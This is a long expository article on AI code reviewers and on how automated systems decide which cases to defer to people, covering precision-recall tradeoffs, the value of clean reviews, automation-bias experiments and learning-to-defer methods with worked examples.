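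3. Each specialist reads the changed lines and any other files it needs. It grades its findings as critical, warning or suggestion. Its instructions also list what not to flag, such as theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions.
4. A coordinating model merges duplicates, drops speculative findings and posts a single review.
5. The system approves the change if it found only suggestions or a lone warning, and blocks the change if it found anything critical.

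In a month, this system completed 131,246 reviews with an average of 1.2 findings each. Cloudflare kept the number low on purpose.

A fraud detector either flags a payment or doesn't, but an AI reviewer can put ten flags on one pull request, each with its own chance of being right and its own reason. The reason lets the author check the flag against the code instead of relying on the system's track record, but it doesn't make the flag more likely to be right. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five language models short programs with descriptions of what each should do. The models often judged correct programs faulty, and they made more mistakes when they also had to explain their verdict and propose a fix. Newer models may do better, but a fluent explanation is still weak evidence that a bug exists.

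### Silence on a line and silence on a whole change

An AI reviewer that comments on 5 lines of a 405-line change is silent on the other 400. Suppose each of those lines has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a defect. The NPV for a line is then 99.9%, but if defects occur independently, the chance that the 400 lines contain at least one is

$$1 - 0.999^{400} \approx 0.33$$

A human reviewer can therefore be right to trust almost any single unmarked line and wrong to trust all of them together.

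In a review with no comments, often called a clean review, the system stays silent about the whole change. The NPV of a clean review is the share of such changes that have no defect, which is much lower than the NPV for a single line without comment. Cloudflare's system gives the author of a clean change an explicit approval, which is closer to the green light in a laboratory experiment than to no signal.

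Comments can also lead a human reviewer to put too much trust in the code left without comment. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from bugs that programmers had found and fixed, and had AI reviewers examine the pull requests that introduced them. The AI reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In roughly a quarter of runs, the faulty file carried a comment about something else. A human reviewer who sees that comment could assume the AI has dealt with the file. Lyell and colleagues' medical students faced the same combination, a false alert next to an error the software had missed.

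*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports an extreme example from a small test with planted bugs. One function used the wrong method of interpolation (estimating values between known points). In all five runs, the AI reviewer missed the error, raised a concern about sorting instead, and declared the code correct.

### How often authors act on a comment

Published acceptance rates for AI comments differ widely, and they count different things. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) classified developers' written replies to comments from CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer, in 239 open-source projects up to September 2025. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's own AI reviewer and reports how often developers changed their code after a comment. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*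 (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covered 300 open-source projects and counted only comments that contained replacement code. It treated a suggestion as adopted if the merged code was closer to the suggestion than to the original.

| Reviewer | What counts as acting on the comment | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | The developer's reply accepts it | 31,073 comments that drew a reply | 36.4% |
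| OpenAI's AI reviewer | The author changes the code | Comments inside OpenAI | 52.7% |
| AI reviewers in 300 projects | The suggested code is in the merged change | 88,011 suggestions | 16.6% |
| Human reviewers in the same projects | The suggested code is in the merged change | 25,673 suggestions | 56.5% |

The CodeRabbit figure leaves out most of the tool's comments, because more than nine in ten of the 332,693 it posted in those projects drew no reply. The share of all comments that developers accepted could be anywhere from 3.4%, if they ignored every unanswered comment, to 94%, if they fixed them all without replying. Developers may also be more likely to reply when they disagree, since someone who agrees can just fix the code.

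Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments they answered, and the remaining 7.3% led to a discussion. Lin and colleagues used a language model to sort the rejections by reason. In 43% of them, the developer said that the problem didn't exist. These clear false alarms make up about 24% of all answered comments. In another 42% of the rejections, the comment was valid but conflicted with a deliberate tradeoff or the developer's own preference. One developer, for example, turned down advice to add error handling because the code was still a prototype. The PPV is nearer 75% if a real weakness that the developer chooses to keep counts as a correct flag, and nearer 40% if it counts as a false alarm.

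OpenAI's 52.7% has no unaided baseline, because nobody knows which of those changes authors would have made without a comment. Compliance also takes little effort. Authors often have Codex, the company's coding agent, make the change, so they may comply only because arguing would take longer. The rate was lower, 46%, for pull requests that Codex wrote entirely.

Zhong and colleagues' comparison with human reviewers suggests that code authors comply much less with AI. Even for suggestions about defects, compliance rates were 16.7% for AI and 53.7% for people. This gap could reflect a difference in accuracy, but human reviewers can also withhold approval, which gives authors a reason to comply even when they disagree. Human reviewers are harder to ignore, too. At least 85% of the conversations started by an AI reviewer ended with its first comment.

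*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026), presented at the Mining Software Repositories conference (MSR), measured whether projects merged pull requests after review. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 pull requests that only AI had reviewed and 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had reviewed. Merge rates don't measure compliance, because an author can ignore every comment and still merge. The reviews may not have caused the difference either, since people may skip the least promising pull requests, which would leave more of those to the AI. The study attributes part of the gap to noisy comments, but it measured noise only in abandoned pull requests, so it can't show that the merged ones had less of it.

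### Why OpenAI chose precision over recall

A cautious AI reviewer has higher precision, another name for the PPV. A talkative one has higher recall, the share of bugs it catches. Trębacz and colleagues chose precision, accepting a modest loss of recall. They argue that defenses often fail because people find them too slow or noisy and stop using them. They want comments whose expected value is as high as possible. If p is the chance that a comment is correct, S is what a correct comment saves, V is the cost of checking any comment and F is the damage from a false alarm, that value is

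$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

Suppose that a correct comment saves 60 minutes of later work, any comment takes 5 minutes to verify, and a false one wastes another 10. The comment's value in minutes is then

$$60p - 5 - 10(1-p) = 70p - 15$$

This is positive when p is above 15/70, or about 21%. A comment with a 50% chance of being right gains 20 minutes on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 8.

The cutoff depends heavily on how much time would be lost if the bug were missed. If the loss would be 600 minutes, a comment is worth posting at a 2.5% chance of being right. A comment about a typo that saves only 5 minutes is never worth posting, because checking it takes as long. The rule therefore favors speculative comments about serious bugs over accurate comments about style.

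Yang and colleagues' benchmark gives an idea of how many bugs AI reviewers miss by commenting only on important findings. They ran the reviewers with a standard prompt, which asks for only those findings, and with one that asks for everything. Among bugs that human reviewers had let through, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 47.8% in its first ten comments with the standard prompt and 55.2% with the broader one. The broader prompt also raised the number of comments per review from 2.8 to 5.0, or about 29 extra comments for each extra known bug. If all the other extra comments were wrong, each extra comment would have about a 3% chance of being right, far below the 21% cutoff. The true chance is probably higher, since some of those comments may have pointed to real problems outside the benchmark.

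OpenAI's formula gives a withheld comment a value of zero. That is correct only if people read the code as carefully as they would have without an AI reviewer. If they skip code because it has no comment, the value is negative.

### What a clean review is worth

Suppose 200 of 1,000 pull requests contain a serious bug. The table shows the same AI reviewer's results at two thresholds for commenting. For simplicity, any comment on a buggy pull request counts as finding the bug.

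| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy pull requests with a comment | 180 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Sound pull requests with a comment | 330 of 800 | 85 of 800 |
| PPV | 35% | 59% |
| Clean reviews | 490 | 795 |
| Clean reviews that hide a bug | 20 (4%) | 80 (10%) |

With the high threshold, comments are right more often, but one clean review in ten misses a bug, instead of one in 25. Clean reviews are also far more common, so four times as many bugs get through with a clean review. Code authors should therefore comply with comments more, and human reviewers should rely less on clean reviews.

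In several experiments, false alarms made people rely less on a system's silence. Human reviewers may therefore put more trust in the clean reviews of an AI reviewer that rarely raises false alarms, even as those reviews become weaker evidence that the code is safe. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance, meaning too much reliance in Meyer's sense, a serious risk and warn that teams could start "treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety." They want people to see the AI reviewer as one layer of defense. Clean reviews are common at OpenAI, where the AI reviewer comments on only 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely.

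The value of a clean AI review also depends on the kind of problem. In Zhong and colleagues' data, more than 95% of AI comments pointed out defects or ways to improve the code. Human reviewers also made such comments, but 31% of their comments on human-written code were questions about matters such as its purpose or context. A clean AI review is therefore weak evidence that a change is a good idea.

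*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of changes to files that tell AI coding agents how to behave in a project. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 valid concerns about these changes, often about missing instructions. Three AI reviewers each raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of them. In 78% of the 446 pull requests, none of the three raised any concern that the human reviewers had. These files are mostly written guidance, so we can't infer much about ordinary bugs from the results, but they show that an AI reviewer's silence can be very weak evidence that a change is free of problems the reviewer doesn't look for.

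### The experiment by Tufano and colleagues

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how an AI review changes what human reviewers find. The 29 developers in the study, all but one working professionals, had an average of 11 years' programming experience. They reviewed small programs, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list, in which the researchers had planted 48 defects. Some were logic bugs, but most were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code.

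The researchers analyzed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions:

- The developer worked without AI.
- The developer started from a review by GPT-4, then a leading model, and could keep, edit or delete its comments.
- The developer started from a review that listed every planted defect. The researchers had prepared it themselves but said that it was automatically generated.

GPT-4's reviews included 42% of the planted defects on average. Developers who started from these reviews kept, on average, 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised but added few of the planted defects it had missed. Their final reviews included a median of 50% of the planted defects, the same as those of developers who worked alone.

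| | Without AI | With GPT-4's review | With the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues of any kind in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues the developer added (average) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Different lines with a comment, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time (average) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |

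Reviews covered about as many lines with the AI as without it, but developers who worked alone commented in more varied places. Those who started from an AI review mostly stayed near its comments. The extra issues in their final reviews tended to be minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and the planted defects averaged 2.2, compared with 1.6 for GPT-4's additional findings. The developers who used AI were no more confident in their reviews, and the differences in time were not statistically significant.

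If the defects that GPT-4 missed were no harder to find than the rest, developers who searched as well as they did when working alone would have found half of the remaining 58% and finished with about 71%. They finished with 50%. This is consistent with developers relying on GPT-4's silence, but the missed defects may have been harder for people to find too. Reading and checking GPT-4's comments also took attention that developers could have spent on the rest of the code, even if they didn't trust its silence. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

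The experiment was also small. The estimated effect of GPT-4's review on the odds of finding a planted defect was almost exactly zero, but the margin of error ran from halving the odds to doubling them. The researchers had to drop some reviews to balance the conditions, and 11 of the 29 developers did not contribute all three reviews. Only one of GPT-4's reviews raised no issues, so the experiment measures how people treat lines without comments when other lines have them, not how they treat a review with no comments.

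Tufano and colleagues recommend that human reviewers read the code themselves before they see the AI's comments. This keeps the comments from steering their search, but it won't save time. It also works when the AI has no comments, because the reviewers have already checked the code themselves.

### What is known about current AI reviewers

AI reviewers have improved greatly since GPT-4. On Yang and colleagues' public benchmark, the best model caught 47.7% of bugs in its first five comments in February 2026 and 71.9% in July. More reliance is reasonable when an AI reviewer misses less, but whether people still search the code it leaves unmarked matters as much as before. By design, human reviewers had caught half of the bugs in the benchmark. Yang and colleagues calculate that these reviewers, who worked without the AI's comments, and the best AI reviewer would together have caught 82.1%.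 If the people had stopped searching wherever the AI was silent, the pair would have caught no more than the AI alone.

The effect on human reviewers still needs testing with current tools. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) calls for controlled and field studies of automation bias (the tendency to defer to automated systems) among people who review AI-written pull requests.

Surveys suggest that developers see the problem. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company in July and August 2026. Among those asked, 54% said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. After relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient. Most (89%) checked whether AI comments were valid, but this only helps them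 find false alarms, not issues the AI missed. Developers had useful strategies for the other main problems with AI review, but not for missed issues.

These answers can't show how much of the shallow reading comes from trust in the AI. AI tools have also increased the number and size of pull requests, and 42% of respondents felt rushed in reviews more often than before, while 13% felt rushed less often. A tired human reviewer may skim a pull request with no AI comments just because the queue is long.

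Following up clean reviews would show directly how many missed a bug. OpenAI reports that fewer of its merged pull requests now need bug fixes, but gives no figures and doesn't separate clean reviews from others. Yang and colleagues' benchmark comes closer, because half of its public bugs had got past human reviewers. The best AI reviewer missed 36% of those bugs in its first five comments, but it averaged 6.8 comments on each of these pull requests, so these weren't clean reviews. AI reviewers also did much worse on private code at a large company, where fewer bugs were visible from the changed lines alone.

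A software team can collect this evidence more easily than a bank can, because version control systems record which change last touched each line. Yang and colleagues used these records to trace bug fixes back to the pull requests that introduced the bugs. A team could do the same and check whether each of those pull requests had received a clean AI review. Tracing can wrongly attribute an older bug to a later change that only tidied the line. Yang and colleagues had a language model check 1,168 links between fixes and pull requests, and it rejected more than a third. Tracing would also miss bugs that nobody has run into yet, so a team would need to plant some bugs of its own as well.

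## How a system decides which cases to hand to a person

An AI code reviewer comments on a change and leaves the decision to people. Other systems, such as the online retailer's fraud software, decide most cases themselves and pass the rest to a person, a step called deferral.

A deferral resembles a flag because both direct a person's attention to a case. But a fraud alert means the payment may be fraudulent, while a deferral means only that the system's designers would rather have a person decide. When such a system stays silent, it has decided the case automatically, and usually nobody sees the decision. The share of cases the system decides itself is its coverage.

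Designers have two main ways to choose which cases a system hands to a person. Selective prediction uses only the model's confidence, while learning to defer also takes into account whether the person would do better.

### Selective prediction

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a system that may leave an item undecided. Suppose a right decision costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and rejecting a case (leaving it undecided) costs c, a number between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability of the answer that the model considers most likely. Deciding costs 1 − p on average and rejecting costs c, so the system should decide only if

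$$p \ge 1 - c$$

If a wrong decision costs $25 and a review costs $5, the ratio c is 0.2, and the system should decide a case itself only when it is at least 80% sure. This rule needs accurate probabilities. If the model is right only 70% of the time when its estimated probability of being correct, p, is 0.90, the system will decide cases it should hand to a person.

In many applications nobody can put a sensible price on an error. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore describe a system by its coverage φ and its selective risk R, which is the error rate among the cases it decides:

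$$\phi = \mathbb{E}[g(x)] \qquad R = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi}$$

Here x is a case, y is its true answer and f(x) is the model's answer. The function g(x) is 1 if the system decides the case and 0 if it doesn't. The loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and 𝔼 is the average over all cases. A system that decides 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 16 of them wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 2%.

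One method turns a target error rate into a confidence cutoff. It sorts a sample of cases with known answers by the model's confidence, then searches for the lowest cutoff at which a statistical upper limit on the error rate stays below the target. Tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, set the limit so that it should fail at most once in 1,000 uses.

| Target error rate | Coverage | Error rate on decided images |
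|---|---|---|
| None (the model decides everything) | 100% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |

With the 1% target, the system rejects about 21% of the images and sends them to a person. We can calculate from these figures that the model would have been wrong on roughly 27% of the rejected images. If we treat a rejection as a flag for a model error, the flag's PPV is about 27%, and the NPV of silence is about 99%.

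*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to set the cutoff. A system can cap the selective risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize the risk. A hospital that must keep errors below 1% would cap the risk, while a platform with a fixed team of reviewers would fix the coverage.

### Learning to defer

Selective prediction takes no account of who handles the rejected cases. A photograph that is too blurred for the model may be too blurred for a person as well. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, count the errors of the model and the person together:

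$$L = P\big(r(x)=0 \text{ and } h(x)\neq y\big) + P\big(r(x)=1 \text{ and } m\neq y\big)$$

The classifier's answer is h(x) and the person's answer is m. The rejector r(x) is 0 when the model decides and 1 when the system defers. The first term is the chance that the system decides a case and gets it wrong, and the second is the chance that it defers a case and the person gets it wrong. The loss L is then the share of final decisions that are wrong, whoever makes them. To minimize it, the system should defer whenever

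$$P(m=y\mid x)\;\ge\;\max_k P(y=k\mid x)$$

The left side is the chance that the person, working unaided, is right about case x. The right side is the chance that the most likely answer k is right, given the model's input. The left side can be higher than any model could reach from x alone. For example, a doctor may know a patient's history when the model has only the X-ray. If a deferral instead costs a fixed amount c, whatever the person answers, minimizing the total cost leads back to Chow's rule.

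Three cases show the difference:

| Case | Model's chance of being right | Person's chance of being right | Who decides with a confidence cutoff of .80 | Who decides with learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .95 | .90 | Model | Model |
| 2 | .70 | .60 | Person | Model |
| 3 | .55 | .85 | Person | Person |
| Expected correct decisions | 2.20 (model alone) | 2.35 (person alone) | 2.40 | 2.50 |

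The cutoff defers the second and third cases, for an expected .95 + .60 + .85 = 2.40 correct decisions. Learning to defer hands over only the third, for an expected .95 + .70 + .85 = 2.50. The second case is hard for the model but harder for the person, so deferring it wastes the person's time and lowers accuracy.

A lower cutoff of .60 would also have deferred only the third case. But no confidence cutoff gives the best result if the person's chance of being right is .85 on the second case and .50 on the third. The best plan is then to defer only the second case, which gives 2.35 correct decisions. A cutoff always defers the third case before the second, so it gives at most 2.30.

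Learning to defer also changes what people can infer from the system's silence. With the .80 cutoff, the model decides only the case on which it is 95% sure. With learning to defer, it also decides the second case, and its decisions are right 82.5% of the time on average. Anyone who takes an automatic decision as a sign that the model was sure would trust it too much. A deferral doesn't show that the model was unsure either, since the system may defer a case on which the model is 90% sure because the person would be right 95% of the time.

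### Training one network to do both

In practice nobody knows these probabilities, so the system has to learn when to defer from examples. Mozannar and Sontag train one network both to answer and to defer:

1. Collect examples that record the case, the true answer and the person's answer.
2. Take a network with one output for each possible answer and add an output for "defer." For ten kinds of image, the network has 11 outputs.
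3. Use the softmax function to turn the outputs into positive shares that add up to 1.
4. Compute the loss below for each example.
5. Adjust the network in small steps to reduce the average loss.
6. In use, defer if the "defer" share is at least as large as every other share. Otherwise, give the answer with the largest share.

$$-\log q_y\;-\;\mathbb{I}[m=y]\,\log q_{\perp}$$

Here q_y is the share of the true answer and q_⊥ is the share of the "defer" output. The symbol 𝕀[m = y] is 1 if the person's answer was right and 0 otherwise. Each term grows as its share shrinks, so training raises the true answer's share on every example but raises the "defer" share only on examples the person got right. The two compete because the shares add up to 1.

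Mozannar and Sontag prove that, given enough data and a flexible enough network, each answer's share settles at its probability divided by 1 + P, where P is the person's chance of being right, and the "defer" share settles at P divided by 1 + P. If the third case has two possible answers, their shares are .55/1.85 = .30 and .45/1.85 = .24, while "defer" gets .85/1.85 = .46, so the system defers. In the second case, the top answer gets .70/1.60 = .44 and "defer" gets .60/1.60 = .38, so the model decides. All shares for a case have the same denominator, so comparing them is the same as comparing the model's chance of being right with the person's.

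The network can't learn directly from the deferral loss, because that loss only counts mistakes. A small change to the network usually leaves the count the same, so training has no direction to follow. Researchers therefore train on a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if pushing it toward its minimum also pushes the deferral loss toward its minimum. Without consistency, training can minimize the surrogate and still produce a network that defers the wrong cases.

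*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A system must choose between two experts and decide whether to acquire extra information for the one it picks. The first expert's expected cost is .10 without the information and .90 with it. The second expert's is .20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without the information. But one natural-looking surrogate scores each expert by twice the square root of the product of the two costs, which gives .60 for the first and .40 for the second. It picks the second expert and doubles the expected cost, because the first expert's score includes the .90 option, which nobody would use.

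Mozannar and Sontag saw a similar failure on CIFAR-10, where a network trained with an earlier, inconsistent loss function never deferred to the person. During training, the classifier's loss on the training images fell to zero while the loss from the person's mistakes stayed the same, so deferring did not lower the training loss.

The consistency guarantee applies only with unlimited data and unrestricted networks. A simpler method is also consistent: train a classifier, train a second model to predict when the person will be right, and let whichever has the higher confidence decide. With the full CIFAR-10 training set, the single network was only about one percentage point more accurate on average than the two separate models. With 2,000 training images, it reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the two models. The person in this test was simulated, and recognized five of the ten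 kinds of object perfectly and guessed on the rest.

Joint training can also let a limited model concentrate on the cases that the person gets wrong. Training the classifier first and the rejector afterward can give worse results, but Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) prove in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* that the possible loss shrinks as the classifier becomes more flexible relative to the rejector. A large modern model may therefore gain little from joint training, though it still has to predict when the person would do better.

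Deferring cases to a fair person can still lead to unfair decisions, because the way the system chooses those cases can add bias. Mozannar and Sontag simulated moderators for tweets and measured how much more often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier alone, 0.03 for the simulated moderator alone, and 0.45 when the two-model method combined them.

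### Few human answers and several experts

Datasets usually record the true answer for every case, but seldom what a particular person would have answered. To test a way of filling this gap, Mozannar and Sontag used real annotations of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images to simulate an average annotator who was right 95.2% of the time. They trained a model on these images to predict when the annotator would be wrong, then used it to fill in the missing information for 50,000 other images.

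The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the method with two separate models. But it deferred 48% of the images, while the other method deferred 21%. The gain over the annotator working alone was about one percentage point. The loss in this experiment did not penalize use of the annotator's time, so the network was not trained to limit it.

Researchers can also choose which cases the person labels. Charusaie and colleagues designed a procedure that first identifies where the person tends to err and then trains the classifier and rejector accordingly. This matters when, for example, a hospital hires a new radiologist and the system has no data on their strengths.

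With several experts, the system sends a case to the expert most likely to be right about it, if that expert is more likely to be right than the model. When the single network is extended to several experts, the usual loss rewards a "defer" output for each expert who is right, as well as the true answer. If six of eight experts are right about a training example, that example therefore gets seven times its normal weight. As a result, easy examples, on which most experts agree, dominate training, although the decision to defer matters most on hard ones.

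Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that several proposed repairs cause new problems. One rewards only a single correct expert per example, which lowers the scores of other experts who were also right and can hide a rare specialist. The paper's own method gives each expert a separate output that estimates that expert's chance of being right. In their tests, only this method stayed stable as they added experts.

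Asking every expert about every training case is also expensive. The method in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) asks at most one expert per case, and is more likely to ask when the deferral rules still under consideration disagree about that expert. It matched the accuracy of training with every expert's answers while using less than 40% of the queries.

### Limited time and queues

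Under the basic rule, the system defers a case to a person even if the person is only slightly better than the model. This is unworkable when people can review very few of the cases. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures from Facebook for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts a month per reviewer.

With a limited budget, a system should defer the cases where a person adds most, which may not be the least certain ones. In the three-case example, deferring the third case adds .30 correct decisions, while deferring either of the others subtracts some. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on how much harm an error would do, what a review costs and whether the reviewer can do anything about the error. When reviewers could check 20% of the answers in its test,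 ranking by review value and ranking by risk alone scored almost the same on the main measure. Review value did better on a second measure, but that result depended on the test's assumptions about which errors reviewers can fix.

Some cases are ambiguous for everyone. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (Peale, Devic and colleagues, 2026) splits the model's expected loss into a part that a stronger decision-maker could remove and a part that nobody could. The system defers only if the removable part is larger than the cost of asking. If the other part is large, it leaves the case undecided or asks for clarification. The method needs several independent labels per case, because disagreement among people distinguishes an ambiguous case from one that is hard only for the model. It gains little when the two parts rise and fall together.

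A case that joins a queue also delays the cases behind it. Lykouris and Weng argue that fixed cutoffs waste reviewers' time. Posts pile up in busy hours, when harmful ones may stay visible while they wait, and reviewers sit idle in quiet hours while the software makes mistakes they could have caught. Their rule sends a post to the queue only if the expected harm from leaving it to the software exceeds the estimated harm from the delay, which grows with the number of similar posts already waiting.

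Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the best moving cutoff for a language model that answers questions and can pass them to experts. When b questions are waiting, the system should defer if the model's chance of being right is below

$$\tau(b) = 1 - \frac{M(b)}{c_e}$$

c_e is the loss from a wrong answer, and M(b) is the total loss from adding one more question to the queue, including later delays. The cutoff also depends on the time left, which this notation omits. If M(b) is constant and the loss from a wrong answer is 1, this is Chow's rule again.

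Suppose a wrong answer costs $25. When the expert queue is empty, a deferral costs $5, and the model defers if its chance of being right is below .80. When the queue is long, a deferral costs $10 and the cutoff drops to .60. A question the model has a .70 chance of getting right goes to an expert when the queue is empty, but the model answers it when the queue is long. The NPV of silence therefore falls when the experts are busiest, and users who see only the answers cannot tell.

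Saketos and colleagues' system learns the right answer only for the questions it defers. If it overestimated the model's accuracy early on, it would stop deferring and never get the answers needed to correct the estimate. It therefore uses the lowest plausible accuracy given the evidence so far, which makes it defer more at the start. Lykouris and Weng's system also sends some posts to reviewers mainly to get training labels.

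### Language models as the automatic decider

A language model can give a probability for its answer, but high confidence doesn't guarantee a right answer. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) asked three small open models questions about company filings, then had each model answer every question eight more times. When all eight repeats agreed with the original answer, that answer was still wrong 15% to 23% of the time. Any cutoff based on agreement would fail to send these errors to a person.

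Wang trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to predict which answers were wrong. For one model, if people could review only 20% of the answers, reviewing the ones the classifier ranked most likely to be wrong would catch 45% of the errors. Using the model's own judgment of its answers would catch 37%, and choosing at random would catch 20%. By these figures, about two-thirds of the reviewed answers would be wrong, a high PPV. But about a fifth of the unreviewed answers would be wrong too, because the model got 30% of all questions wrong and people could check only 20%. The classifier worked less well when Wang applied it to a different set of financial questions.

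Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built a similar second model for content moderation. The language model could answer yes, no, "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition," the last for content that the rules don't clearly cover. The second model used this answer, the language model's stated confidence and the probabilities of its possible answers to estimate the chance that the answer was right. If that chance was too low, the system sent the case to a person.

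The table compares this method with a simple one that deferred cases when the language model's two most likely answers were close in probability. It covers about 900 test cases, 150 of which GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, got wrong. The counts are calculated from the published scores.

| | Gap between top two answers | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases deferred | 331 | 148 |
| Deferred cases that the language model had wrong | 117 | 105 |
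| PPV of a deferral | 35% | 71% |
| Cases decided automatically | 569 | 752 |
| Automatic decisions that were wrong | 33 | 45 |
| NPV of silence | 94% | 94% |

The second model sent fewer than half as many cases to people as the simple method, and the cases it didn't flag were about as reliable. It is less clear whether deferral saves money. Bachar and colleagues put the cost of a review at 0.64 times the cost of a missed error. The simple method's 331 reviews therefore cost as much as 212 missed errors. The language model made only 150 errors in total, so the simple method loses money even if reviewers fix all of them. With the second model, 148 reviews and 45 missed errors cost as much as about 140 missed errors, which is about 7% less than the cost of having no reviews.

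Bachar and colleagues report a much larger saving, from $127 to $38. But their formula counts the benefit of each error a reviewer catches twice, once by removing it from the count of missed errors and again by subtracting the avoided loss. On a harder set of videos, the second model clearly helped with some language models and made little difference with others.

A system can also try a better model on a case before handing it to a person. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) describes a small language model that passes doubtful cases to a larger one, which passes them to an expert only if the uncertainty is still too high.

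### What these methods assume about the person

Most of these methods assume that a person judges a deferred case as they would any other. In the deferral loss, the person's answer m depends on the case but not on whether the system deferred it. The training examples usually come from people who labeled an ordinary mix of cases, while a person working with the finished system sees only deferred cases. Saketos and colleagues go further and assume that experts are always right, and Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers can see the true harm of a post.

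Some recent methods let the person's accuracy vary over time. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates experts who warm up and then tire as deferred cases accumulate, so each deferral makes the expert less accurate later. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) presents a system that tracks how often the person has recently been right and defers less when their accuracy drops. The paper cites a study in which radiologists correctly cleared 83% of healthy mammograms early in the morning and 72% late in the morning. Both methods beat those that assumed constant accuracy, but only with simulated experts. Neither models a person who judges a case differently because the system deferred it, which the experiments in the next section address.

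In the three-case example, deferring the third case helps only if the person's chance of being right on it stays above the model's .55. If a person who knows that the model was unsure guesses more readily, and their chance falls from .85 to .50, the expected number of correct decisions is 2.15, compared with 2.20 if the model decides all three cases.

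## How people treat the cases handed to them and those decided without them

Experiments show that the message that comes with a deferred case can make a person's judgment of it better or worse.

### What a deferral means

Unlike a fraud alert, a deferral may give no reason to lean either way. If a model defers because it can't determine whether a photograph contains an animal, the deferral is not evidence for or against one. The useful response is to look carefully and decide without the model.

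Meyer's word "reliance" still works for the automatic decisions that nobody checks, and the NPV still measures how far that reliance is justified.

"Compliance" fits deferral less well, because a "bad" case can only be one that the model would get wrong. Someone who took a deferral to mean that the model was wrong would reverse its answer. On a yes-or-no question, that is a mistake unless the model is wrong on more than half of the cases it defers. Complying with a deferral therefore has to mean making an effort and judging the case independently.

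This also changes how to measure compliance. Wiczorek and colleagues measure it by the shift in a person's cutoff, which suits alarms. A pure deferral should leave the cutoff unchanged and improve the person's ability to tell good cases from bad ones, which signal detection theory measures as z_hit − z_false alarm. Someone who responded perfectly to a pure deferral would therefore score zero on the cutoff measure.

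However, many deferrals are also mild alarms, because when bad cases are rare, the cases a model is unsure about are more likely than average to be bad. The cutoff should therefore move as well. For example, 15% of the payments in the online retailer's review queue were fraudulent.

### Four messages about the same photographs

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested how the wording of a deferral affects people. They used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten such photographs show no animal, because heat or wind set off the camera. A model filtered out the empty photographs and deferred to people when its score fell in an uncertain middle range.

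The researchers recruited 198 people online, taught them about the photographs and the AI model, and gave them ten practice examples with help from the model, which was wrong on one. Each person then judged 80 photographs that the model had deferred, 20 with each of four messages. The researchers chose the photographs so that half contained an animal and the model was right on half. They didn't tell participants that the model had deferred all 80.

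| Message shown with the photograph | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56% |
| The model deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |

The last two figures are calculated from the published averages. Telling people only that the model had deferred worked best. It beat no message by 3.5 points, a statistically clear difference. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants took this message to mean the photograph was difficult, and so concentrated harder. They didn't record how long people took, so this explanation is untested.

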